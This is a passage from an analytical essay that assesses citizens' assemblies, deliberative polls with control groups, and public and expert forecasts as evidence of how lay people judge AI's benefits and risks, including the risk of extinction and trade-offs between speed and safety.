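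Four of the five groups also asked for a new public body. The Australians wanted an independent board to manage a charter for health AI, and the Swiss wanted a federal office for AI and an independent audit body. The Irish jury wanted a regulator and a commissioner, as RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare* reports, and Snohomish County's residents proposed a "human oversight board" of technical experts, county staff and community members. It is reassuring that separate groups reached such similar conclusions, but a group that recommends an oversight board may only be handing it the hard question of how much risk is worth taking.

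The Belgian panel avoided a trade-off over jobs that members in Snohomish County faced. The panel almost unanimously approved a message that AI "must help people without replacing them", but did not say what should happen when replacing people is cheaper. In Snohomish County, members debated a similar proposal, that the county should use AI to help its employees but not to replace whole departments or types of job. Jessica Rhodes, who had joined because she was "very against AI", told KNKX that the county could not justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their work. The proposal won 79% of the vote but needed 80%, so it failed by one vote if all 29 members voted.

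The same assembly struggled with error rates. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system that an audit found wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. Neither figure makes sense for every system. A tool that gets 5% of words wrong in meeting notes may still save time, but a camera that misreads 5% of licence plates could lead police to stop innocent drivers every day. The Australian jury had a better rule, that AI must perform at least as well as current health care, which makes the limit stricter where people already do well.

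The Belgians did weigh AI's benefits against one harm that worried them, its use of energy and water. They decided that the environmental damage was acceptable when a system did enough good, for instance by saving lives in hospitals, and suggested financial penalties for applications that did not.

### Disagreement

Thirteen of the Australian jury's 15 recommendations had unanimous support. But the jury kept only recommendations that at least 24 members supported, so its least controversial ideas were the most likely to survive, which makes the unanimity less impressive. People can all agree that the benefits of AI should outweigh its harms and still disagree about nearly every system a hospital might buy.

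The Snohomish assembly also required 80% support, but it published the proposals that fell short. Several dozen of them had between 50% and 80% support, which gives a better idea of how much the members disagreed.

Belgian members raised good objections to their own panel's work. One thought making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage would mostly punish research, and asked whether the polluter was the developer or the user. Another asked why AI should pay for its energy use when other software did not. Some admitted they knew too little about economics to say much about it, and the panel proposed that another group of citizens study the subject. People who could not reason about policy would be unlikely to notice the gaps in their knowledge so readily.

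Facilitators sometimes limited disagreement. Rhodes complained that the Snohomish County facilitators were "very dismissive" when members raised the environmental effects of data centres. The director of Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

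### Did members notice anything that experts had missed?

None of these groups produced a case as clear as the sheep farmers' warning about fences, partly because organisers rarely recorded whether a member or a witness first made a good point. The Coventry juror who noticed the skew in the kidney data may have thought of it alone or heard something similar that week.

The British juries provided evidence that professionals had lacked about what people would give up to get an explanation. Doctors who prefer explainable AI may assume that patients feel the same. Thirty-six jurors can't prove that assumption wrong, but their views are a reason to check it.

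Members also broadened the discussion. The Swiss assembly wanted more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance, so that people would keep meeting each other in a world full of AI. Few AI specialists would include such funding in a national AI strategy, but it is a reasonable response to the worry that people will come to depend on chatbots for company. The proposal supports Wynne's view that lay people can ask questions that experts leave out.

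The Belgian panel was surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) as a low risk. It wanted the EU to class them as high risk, citing elections, bullying and fake nude images. EU lawmakers had already considered deepfakes, so the panel disagreed with them about how much deepfakes matter.

Assembly members sometimes missed out on relevant knowledge themselves. The Snohomish assembly heard from professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county employees, because the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Members were alarmed to find that emergency call handlers already used an AI tool that helps them decide what to ask, and worried that AI would replace the call handlers. A call handler could have told them how the tool works in practice. The assembly's rules applied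 to county employees, whose experience was as relevant as that of residents.

### Who takes part and who briefs them

Most people who receive an invitation ignore it. In Australia, 109 eligible people responded to 6,000 letters, or 1.8%. In Belgium, 16,200 letters drew 1,170 positive replies, or 7.2%. Ireland took applications instead of inviting people by lottery, and RTÉ reported that any adult living there could apply.

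Organisers can correct some of the resulting bias by choosing carefully among the volunteers. The Swiss figures show how well this works:

| | Survey respondents | Willing to attend | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| With higher education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The organisers more than made up for the excess of graduates, but people on the right remained slightly under-represented. Quotas also can't correct for traits that nobody measures. Before the Belgian panel met, its members gave an average score of 4.9 out of 5 to the statement that AI has many useful applications. In the Swiss survey, only 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society. The questions differ, but the Belgian panel's members were plainly not sceptical about AI.

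Even without such bias, a random sample of 36 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. An error of that size could explain System A's narrow lead over System B for criminal justice, but not the difference in support for the black box between kidney matching (92%) and criminal justice (22%).

The briefings may have introduced bias too. In Australia all four expert speakers had co-written the study, and nobody told the jurors who had chosen the evidence. The invitation included the question "How do we use artificial intelligence to check for diseases", which presupposed that AI should be used for this, although the letter also described the dangers and the jury's formal question included the words "if any". In Ireland the organiser's members included patients who hoped that AI would help people with rare diseases.

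The Swiss assembly is the most awkward case. EPFL organised it, an EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture, and the members then recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. The members might have suggested this anyway, since 57% of respondents to the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but it is much harder for members to notice what a lecturer has left out than to judge what they have been told.

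Organisers also tend to evaluate their own assemblies and juries. Frost and colleagues concluded that the Australian jury had met 67 of 77 criteria, but most of the evaluators had helped to run it. They were open about its faults, reporting that three jurors felt not everyone had an equal chance to speak. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* named FIDE North America both to advise on the design and to evaluate the result.

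The British organisers ran a second jury, which is a good way to find out how much the results depend on who the jurors are. The Australian organisers ran only one, and say reviewers have questioned whether anyone should trust a single jury. A stronger test would also give the second jury different witnesses and facilitators, but it would cost more.

### Catastrophic risk

These groups provide very little evidence of how lay people would judge the risk of an AI catastrophe, mainly because nobody asked them about it. The Australian and Irish juries considered health care, and the Snohomish assembly considered county services.

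The Swiss are an exception, because they could choose their own priorities. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were that concerned about job losses. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI made up 21% of answers about what Swiss AI policy should prioritise, compared with 6% for economic considerations.

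The assembly's proposals cover matters such as public education, retraining, copyright and cybercrime, but none deals directly with losing control of AI. The closest passage is in the preamble, where members ask for limits on what AI systems can decide on their own and call AI a "good servant, bad master".

The speakers covered how AI works, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, and members had four days to learn about AI and do all their writing, so it would be wrong to conclude that they had considered the danger of losing control of AI and dismissed it. They may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about the most powerful systems, which companies elsewhere develop. An assembly that heard specialists argue about loss of control might have written something different. Campaigners have since proposed national and global assemblies on such questions.

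The Belgian panel came closest to addressing the trade-off between safety and delay. One member wrote a poem comparing AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, and the panel called for global agreements on AI, citing treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines among the precedents. It recognised that such agreements might slow AI development in Europe while other powers went ahead. The panel wrote that it was "important to maintain the balance" between promoting European values and developing AI quickly, but did not say how much speed it would give up.

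## The 2020s: deliberative polls on AI and their control groups

The Belgian panel had no control group, so nobody can say how much of its members' growing trust in AI came from the panel. Since 2022, researchers have run several deliberative polls on AI with control groups. Participants usually became more favourable to AI as they learned about it, which complicates the case against the deficit model. They still wanted safeguards, in some cases stricter ones.

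### Participants and controls

A polling company first surveys a large sample of the public and asks who would be willing to join a discussion. The organisers then divide the volunteers, ideally at random, into participants and a control group. The participants get the usual balanced briefing, small-group discussions and chance to question experts, while the control group gets none of this. Afterwards both groups answer the original survey again.

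*Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes a well-known deliberative poll from 2019, in which 523 Americans travelled to Dallas to discuss immigration, health care and three other divisive subjects. Deliberative polls on AI have mostly taken place by video, on a platform developed at Stanford University. Software moderates the discussion by managing the queue to speak, prompting quiet people and stepping in when someone is rude.

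The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the event. Researchers subtract its change from the participants' change, and call the result the difference in differences:

DiD = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average answers before and after the event, and C₁ and C₂ are the controls' averages. If support for a proposal rises by 1.0 among participants and by 0.4 among controls, the event's estimated effect is 0.6.

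This allows for groups that start at different levels. But it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which nobody can check directly.

### Meta's 2023 forum

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part over a weekend, and another 1,108 served as controls. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts.

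One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, "even if the user is not informed". People rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The average among American participants fell from 5.11 to 4.15. Among American controls it fell from 5.14 to 4.77. So

DiD = (4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59.

Nearly two fifths of the fall would probably have happened without the deliberation. News about AI may have made the control group warier, or the first survey may have made them think about a question they had never considered.

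The same proposal shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be.

| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.96 | −0.37 | −0.59 |

In the German poll, the control group's views shifted about half as far as the participants' did, even though the controls attended no sessions, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Without a control group, the German result would have looked as convincing as the American one.

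This happened with many of the forum's 36 rated proposals. American participants changed their average rating significantly on 16 of them, but they changed significantly more than the controls on only four. Across all four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with controls were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. So the forum changed some opinions, but on most questions it had no detectable effect. It may have had small effects that the study missed, since detecting a difference between two groups' changes takes more participants than detecting a change in one group. Chang and colleagues point out that an unchanged opinion is still informative if people kept it after hearing the arguments against it.

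The clearest changes concerned privacy. The share of Americans who opposed the secret use of past conversations rose from 36% to 52%. Support for using them if people know about it and can delete their history rose from 67% to 78%. This change was significantly larger than the controls' in every country except Germany.

Before deliberation, 34% of American participants wanted chatbots to say in every reply that they are bots. Afterward only 19% did, and more people preferred an occasional reminder or a notice when they sign up. Hardly anyone in any country wanted no notice at all. These seem like sensible compromises, since people soon stop reading a warning that appears in every message.

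Participants also learned a modest amount. They answered five questions about chatbots before and after, and the briefing contained all the answers. The biggest gains were on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, where correct answers rose from 34% to 50% in the United States and from 40% to 60% in Germany. But only 37% of American participants could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work by the end, up from 30%, and in Brazil the proportion fell slightly. The gains came mostly from people who had first answered "don't know", rather than from people correcting a wrong answer.

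### Who turned up

The polling company YouGov recruited people for Meta's forum from panels that they had already chosen to join.

| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Interviewed | 16,344 |
| Interested in taking part | 5,476 |
| Invited | 3,974 |
| Took part | 1,545 |

YouGov assigned the other 1,502 interested people to the control groups, and 1,108 of them (74%) completed the second survey, compared with 39% of those invited to the forum. The rate was higher among controls because they only had to fill in another questionnaire, while participants had to give up a weekend.

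Unequal turnout weakens the comparison even if the two groups were identical when YouGov formed them. Suppose 40% of volunteers are enthusiasts who read about AI in their spare time, and their support for it would rise by 0.5 points that month with or without a forum. The other 60% would not change their minds. If only the enthusiasts attend, the participants' average rises by 0.5. The control group includes both kinds of people, so its average rises by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The difference in differences is 0.3, even though the forum had no effect on anyone.

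The remedy is to also survey the people who were invited but did not attend, and to compare everyone invited with all the controls. Suppose the invited group moved 0.3 points more than the controls. If an invitation alone changes nobody's mind, the whole difference comes from the 39% who attended, so the forum moved them by 0.3 ÷ 0.39, or about 0.8 points. But the organisers sent the second survey only to people who had attended.

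Chang and colleagues checked whether participants and controls gave similar answers at the start. The two groups differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, but on 13 of the 36 in Germany. The results from the first three countries are reassuring, although people who start with the same opinion may still be changing their minds in different ways.

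The largest German result concerned a proposal that chatbots should take their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. Participants' support rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while controls' support fell from 6.02 to 5.49. The difference in differences is 1.01, and more than half of it comes from the fall among controls, who did not attend. If the controls' first average was unusually high partly by chance, it would tend to fall back in the next survey. This is called regression to the mean, and a difference in differences can make it look like an effect of the event.

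Participants may also have differed from the public. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, but it had no official figures on curiosity about AI to weight by. ChatGPT was less than a year old, yet about 60% of participants had already used it or something like it. The platform's automated moderator may have put off people who dislike AI.

Other polls have had similar trouble retaining respondents. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national poll in which only 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups completed the second survey.

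### Norway's stronger test

The best experiment took place in Norway in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who learned about AI would support the government using it to make decisions. The three decisions were where in the country to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole.

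Arnesen explains in *Enhancing public sector AI* that the control group also deliberated, because half of the experiment was about capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Both groups read a briefing, talked online and questioned experts for five hours, but only one discussed AI. People in both groups had been willing to spend a day on public policy, and both groups experienced whatever pleasure or flattery comes with being consulted. A difference between the groups is therefore much more likely to come from what people heard about AI than from either of these.

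The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The AI group had 118 people and the control group had 89.

| Use of AI | AI group, before and after | Controls, before and after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | 0.80 |
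| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | 0.97 |

The last column comes from subtracting the averages. The published statistical models give slightly larger effects, from 0.85 to 1.00.

These are large changes for five hours of deliberation, and the controls' views hardly moved. On parole, the AI group went from slightly opposed to slightly in favour. Parole was still the least popular use of AI at the end, which makes sense because a mistake can keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous.

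This is the strongest evidence for the persuasion claim in any study of AI described so far, but it has weaknesses. The researchers drew 24,001 people from the national population register and ended up with 207, fewer than one in a hundred. According to the register, 61% of participants had been through higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and few were over 70. Weighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but the weights did not correct for education.

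Participants also received the briefing for their own topic in advance, so anyone bored by AI could have dropped out of the AI group. That group did report knowing slightly more about AI at the start. Participants rated their own knowledge instead of being tested, so the reported rise in knowledge may partly be a rise in confidence.

The questions were also fairly easy to agree with. One was whether the welfare agency "should be open to" using AI. Someone could agree and still expect a human to make the final decision, or want a right of appeal. The poll shows that information made people more willing to consider AI in government, but it doesn't show what conditions they would insist on.

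### Colorado's AI law

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a deliberative poll held three years later, in October 2025, on the proposals in Colorado's AI act. The law covers systems that make predictions about people, such as those used to choose job applicants or tenants, but not chatbots. Participants discussed work, health care, housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use these systems.

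The law was in difficulty by then. Colorado's legislature had passed it in 2024 to make developers protect people from foreseeable risks, including discrimination by algorithms. Government Technology reports that lawmakers later postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. According to StateScoop, a working group then agreed on a plan to revise it after months of argument between consumer advocates and the technology industry. People polled on such a law have to judge duties that companies were lobbying over, which is harder than endorsing transparency in general.

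The lab's summary covers the design of the poll rather than its findings. There were 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado groups are too small to detect most changes of opinion. Suppose that people's ratings change by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The margin of error for a difference in differences is then roughly

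1.96 × 3 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. This gives about 0.5 points for the national poll and 1.1 for Colorado. Only one of the 30 significant effects in Meta's 2023 forum was larger than 1.1. A null result in the Colorado groups would therefore tell lawmakers very little about whether residents had changed their minds.

### AI agents and AI glasses

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking a flight or paying a bill. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash were the industry partners. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy.

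Participants liked the idea of agents doing repetitive, low-risk jobs and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) says people were more open to risky uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing a payment. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

A company could interpret this as permission to sell financial agents as long as they have an approval button, and a regulator could equally conclude that agents without one should be illegal. The two summaries also give no control group figures, so it's unclear how much of this caution or openness people had before they arrived.

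The lab and Meta held another pair of forums on AI glasses and similar devices, which can record and interpret the wearer's surroundings. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports a total of about 550 participants in the United States and India. The report on the 319 American participants came out in June 2026.

Participants became much more definite about who should control the camera. Opposition to glasses that determine automatically when to record rose from 55% before the event to 73% afterwards, and support for recording only when the wearer says so rose from 73% to 86%. They worried about strangers who had not agreed to be filmed, though some made an exception for disabled people who might need glasses that interpret their surroundings continuously. That is a good exception, because a blind person who had to approve every image would lose that continuous help.

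According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants learned a lot about definitions but little about how AI works. The share who knew the meaning of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, while the share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose from 12% to 13%.

The control data are less useful here than in the 2023 report. The lab compared participants with controls only at the start, when the two groups were very similar. It did not publish the controls' later answers alongside the participants' changes, so readers cannot calculate a difference in differences.

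### More favourable to AI, and still in favour of safeguards

Meta's forums have asked people in nine countries whether AI has a positive impact, and in every case more people said yes after deliberating. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the 2024 forum, which involved about 900 participants in five countries.

| Year | Country | Before | After |
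|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

These are simple before-and-after figures, and some of the smaller rises might disappear if the control groups' changes were subtracted. But Norway had a good control group, and the results there moved in the same direction, so the whole pattern is probably not an accident.

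A briefing and a discussion often do make people more favourable to ordinary uses of AI, and critics of the deficit model should accept this. It is roughly what the persuasion claim predicts if the experts are AI specialists.

However, the weekend changed opinion less than the two years between the American forums did. Americans in 2025 were less positive after deliberating than Americans in 2023 had been beforehand. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but a company that relied on briefings to win people over would still have lost support overall.

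By the same logic, specific objections to AI should have faded, but many grew. The Americans who discussed AI glasses became more positive about AI's effect on their lives, and more hostile to leaving the glasses unregulated:

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on my life | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses at work or school | 26.8% | 17.4% |
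| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% |

The last row overstates the change. About one in ten people had no opinion on government control at first, and most of them had formed one by the end, so support and opposition could both have grown. The average rating rose from 4.05 to 4.25, which was not significant. Participants wanted rules but did not much trust governments to write them. For public places, 68% preferred to let people decide for themselves according to social norms, even though 65% opposed having no rules. Those answers are hard to reconcile unless people wanted a few firm rules, with social norms covering everything else.

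In some cases people relaxed their demands. German participants in 2023 became more willing to let adults use chatbots for romance, and the change was larger than in the German control group. But 78% of the participants still thought chatbots should offer only friendly companionship.

As participants learned about AI, they became less uneasy about the technology in general and clearer about what they would not accept. They did not come to want AI companies to do as they liked. This looks more like ordinary consumer judgement than ignorance or conversion.

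### Could the briefings or the sponsors explain it?

Meta sells chatbots and AI glasses, and it helped to run forums whose participants became more favourable to AI, which is reason enough to look for bias. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said the 2023 shift showed "the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion", according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. But the published control-group tables cover the proposals and not this general attitude, so they don't establish that the discussion caused the shift.

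The briefing doesn't seem to have been one-sided, judging by what participants learned. In the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots save companies time and money rose from 71% to 75%, while the share who agreed that chatbots copy the biases in their training data rose more, from 57% to 69%. A briefing designed to promote chatbots would probably have included less about bias.

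The choice of questions is a greater concern. Participants in the glasses forum discussed who should set the rules for AI glasses, but not whether companies should sell them. Those in the 2023 forum discussed how chatbots should behave, but not how fast Meta should develop more powerful ones. People can take part in a fair discussion of these questions and still come away thinking that the larger decisions are already settled. The results also do not show how people would respond to a briefing on losing control of AI, which might well make them more worried.

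Trying the technology may also have changed people's minds. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% around the 2023 forum. Someone who had heard mainly alarming stories and then got help with a recipe could reasonably feel better about AI without having learned how it works. This explanation would fit the modest gains on the knowledge questions. It could also reconcile the forums' results with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, since familiarity with a product is different from technical knowledge.

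Commercial sponsorship can't explain the Norwegian result. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, published by NORCE, the research centre that hosted the project, names the Research Council of Norway as the funder. Deliberation also doesn't automatically make people favour the proposals they discuss. The Gazette reports that in an American poll, support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

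An experiment with chatbots offers a partial check on the briefings. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models for about ten minutes. About half of the 65 proposals came from Meta's 2023 forum. Participants' opinions tended to move in the same direction as opinions had in the original polls. Controls who chatted with a model about travel showed no such pattern.

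This suggests that the forum's results did not depend entirely on Meta's briefing or on pressure from other members of the group. However, AI companies made all six models, including one made by Meta, and the models may have learned from the forum's published results. The experiment also tested opinions on particular proposals, not whether people thought AI was good for them.

Meta's forums and the Norwegian poll gave everyone who discussed AI the same briefing. A better test would give a random half of the participants a briefing written by a company and the other half one written by its critics. If both halves became more favourable to AI, the choice of briefing could not be the main reason.

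## 2019 to 2026: what surveys and forecasts show about public judgement of AI risk

The deliberative polls mostly asked people what they wanted from AI, which has no right or wrong answer. Since 2022, researchers have also asked experts, ordinary people and skilled forecasters to predict what AI will be able to do by particular dates, and these predictions can be checked once the dates pass. Ordinary people did badly, but the experts and skilled forecasters did not do well either.

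### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The organisers also questioned a sample of educated members of the public. By 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, a gap like that between an average participant and one who beats only three in every hundred.

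This is good evidence that the public is worse at factual questions of this kind, although we can't tell from the scores whether people lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. But many of the questions were about climate technology or weapons, and the skilled forecasters were also far too cautious about AI. For the four AI results (scores on three tests and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad), the experts had given what happened a 24.6% chance on average, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change.

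The institute then began a larger project, with regular surveys of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The last row below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

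| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 50% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI by 2030 | 10% | 18% | 5.7% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. AI scored 44 percentage points higher on it than the public had forecast for 2030, and 19 points higher than experts had, more than three years early. On software tasks, AI passed the public's forecast for December before the survey closed.

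Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concluded that the public and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd also underestimated it, predicting a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026.

Experts did no better than the public at forecasting one of the biggest surprises. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, and only one had been solved when the panel began. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, and the public's forecasts were much the same. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI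 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for this sort of achievement. If the solution is correct, that median was about 28 years too late.

Forecasters did better on some other questions. Todd points out that most correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined separate forecasts of how AI would do on five tests in 2025. The median forecast was about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

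The public was also slower to change its mind. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Over those nine months, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, the experts' by 0.20, and the public's by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. People who don't follow AI news may not have heard what had changed.

These results support the knowledge claim. They also weaken the case for keeping quiet about AI for fear of alarming people, since the public's usual mistake was to expect too little from the technology.

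### Estimates of extinction risk

People who are good at predicting test scores don't necessarily know how dangerous AI is. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The scores so far don't show which group to believe, or that the public, which scored low, has a worse estimate than either.

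*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. A knowledge deficit among experts may explain the difference in worry, but it may also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Critics of science literacy surveys raise the same objection.

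Answers also depend on who is asked and how. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is about an audience at Harvard University.

In this 2026 survey of a Harvard audience, the median answer before the event was a 40–60% chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%. People who choose to attend an evening event on AI risk are unlikely to be typical. The questions also differed, because the Harvard audience picked from ranges instead of writing a number and was asked about a future in which AI development was "unimpeded".

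Polls about when advanced AI will arrive are just as sensitive to wording. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a median public forecast of two years for "artificial general intelligence" and five for "human-level" AI, though many researchers use these terms for much the same thing. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a Future of Life Institute poll, found that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years. Yet the public in the forecasting panel did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037. People seem to overestimate progress when a question uses an impressive label and underestimate it when the question describes a particular task. A government that wants to know what the public expects should ask about tasks.

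### How bad would extinction be?

People can agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still disagree about how bad it would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber drew on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Extinction is the worst of the three, but someone who thinks it uniquely bad will also see a bigger difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second, because only extinction rules out all later generations.

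Only about 23% of participants found extinction uniquely bad. The proportion rose to about 44% when the victims were zebras, and to about 47% when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. When the researchers spelled out the long-term consequences, it rose to about half. When they also described a very long and much happier future that humanity would miss, it rose to about 77%.

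Schubert and colleagues concluded that people had been thinking about the immediate deaths and not about the future. A briefing can correct that, but about half of those who heard about the long-term consequences still did not find extinction uniquely bad. They may care more about people who are already alive, as some philosophers do. The researchers also questioned a small group of people committed to reducing existential risk, most of whom found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. So the AI risk communities may disagree with the public about how bad extinction would be, as well as how likely it is.

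The effect of describing a happy future also shows how easily a briefing could push people towards one answer. If organisers told a citizens' jury that humanity's future will be wonderful, which nobody knows, the jury would make more cautious recommendations.

For many decisions, the disagreement matters less than philosophers might expect. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance that AI kills everyone from 5% to 4% would save 80 million lives on average. That is a strong reason to act, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

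### Trading speed for safety

In most polls, respondents can support AI safety without considering what they would give up for it. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, notes that pollsters have rarely measured opinions on AI regulation against its trade-offs.

One way to make people choose is a conjoint experiment, which *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses. Respondents see two imaginary proposals for regulating AI, whose features vary at random. One might aim to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" through international rules, and the other to strengthen "technological innovation in AI" through national ones. Respondents pick the one they prefer and rate their support for each. The effect of the safety aim is

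P(chosen | safety) − P(chosen | innovation).

If people chose safety proposals 60% of the time and innovation proposals 40%, the effect would be 20 percentage points. Because the features vary independently, a dislike of international rules would not distort the result.

Respondents also say whether they expect AI to affect them personally, and whether for better or worse, so researchers can check whether people who expect to lose out are keener on safety. But the proposals don't specify how much innovation people would lose or how much safer they would be, so someone who would accept a six-month delay could give the same answer as someone who would accept a delay of twenty years.

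A better experiment would specify both the length of the delay and the reduction in risk. Half of the respondents could consider a two-year delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and the other half the same delay with a cut from 5% to 1%, which is four times as large. If support were the same in both groups, people would be neglecting scope, as Yudkowsky feared. If support were much higher in the second group, that would count against the competence claim.

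Economic models at least show that wanting to go slowly need not be irrational. Suppose that a year of life is worth 5 − 1/c, where c is a person's income as a multiple of today's, and that being dead is worth 0. Life today is then worth 4, and a tenfold rise in income takes it to 4.9. If building AI makes everyone ten times richer but kills everyone with probability p, it is worth building when

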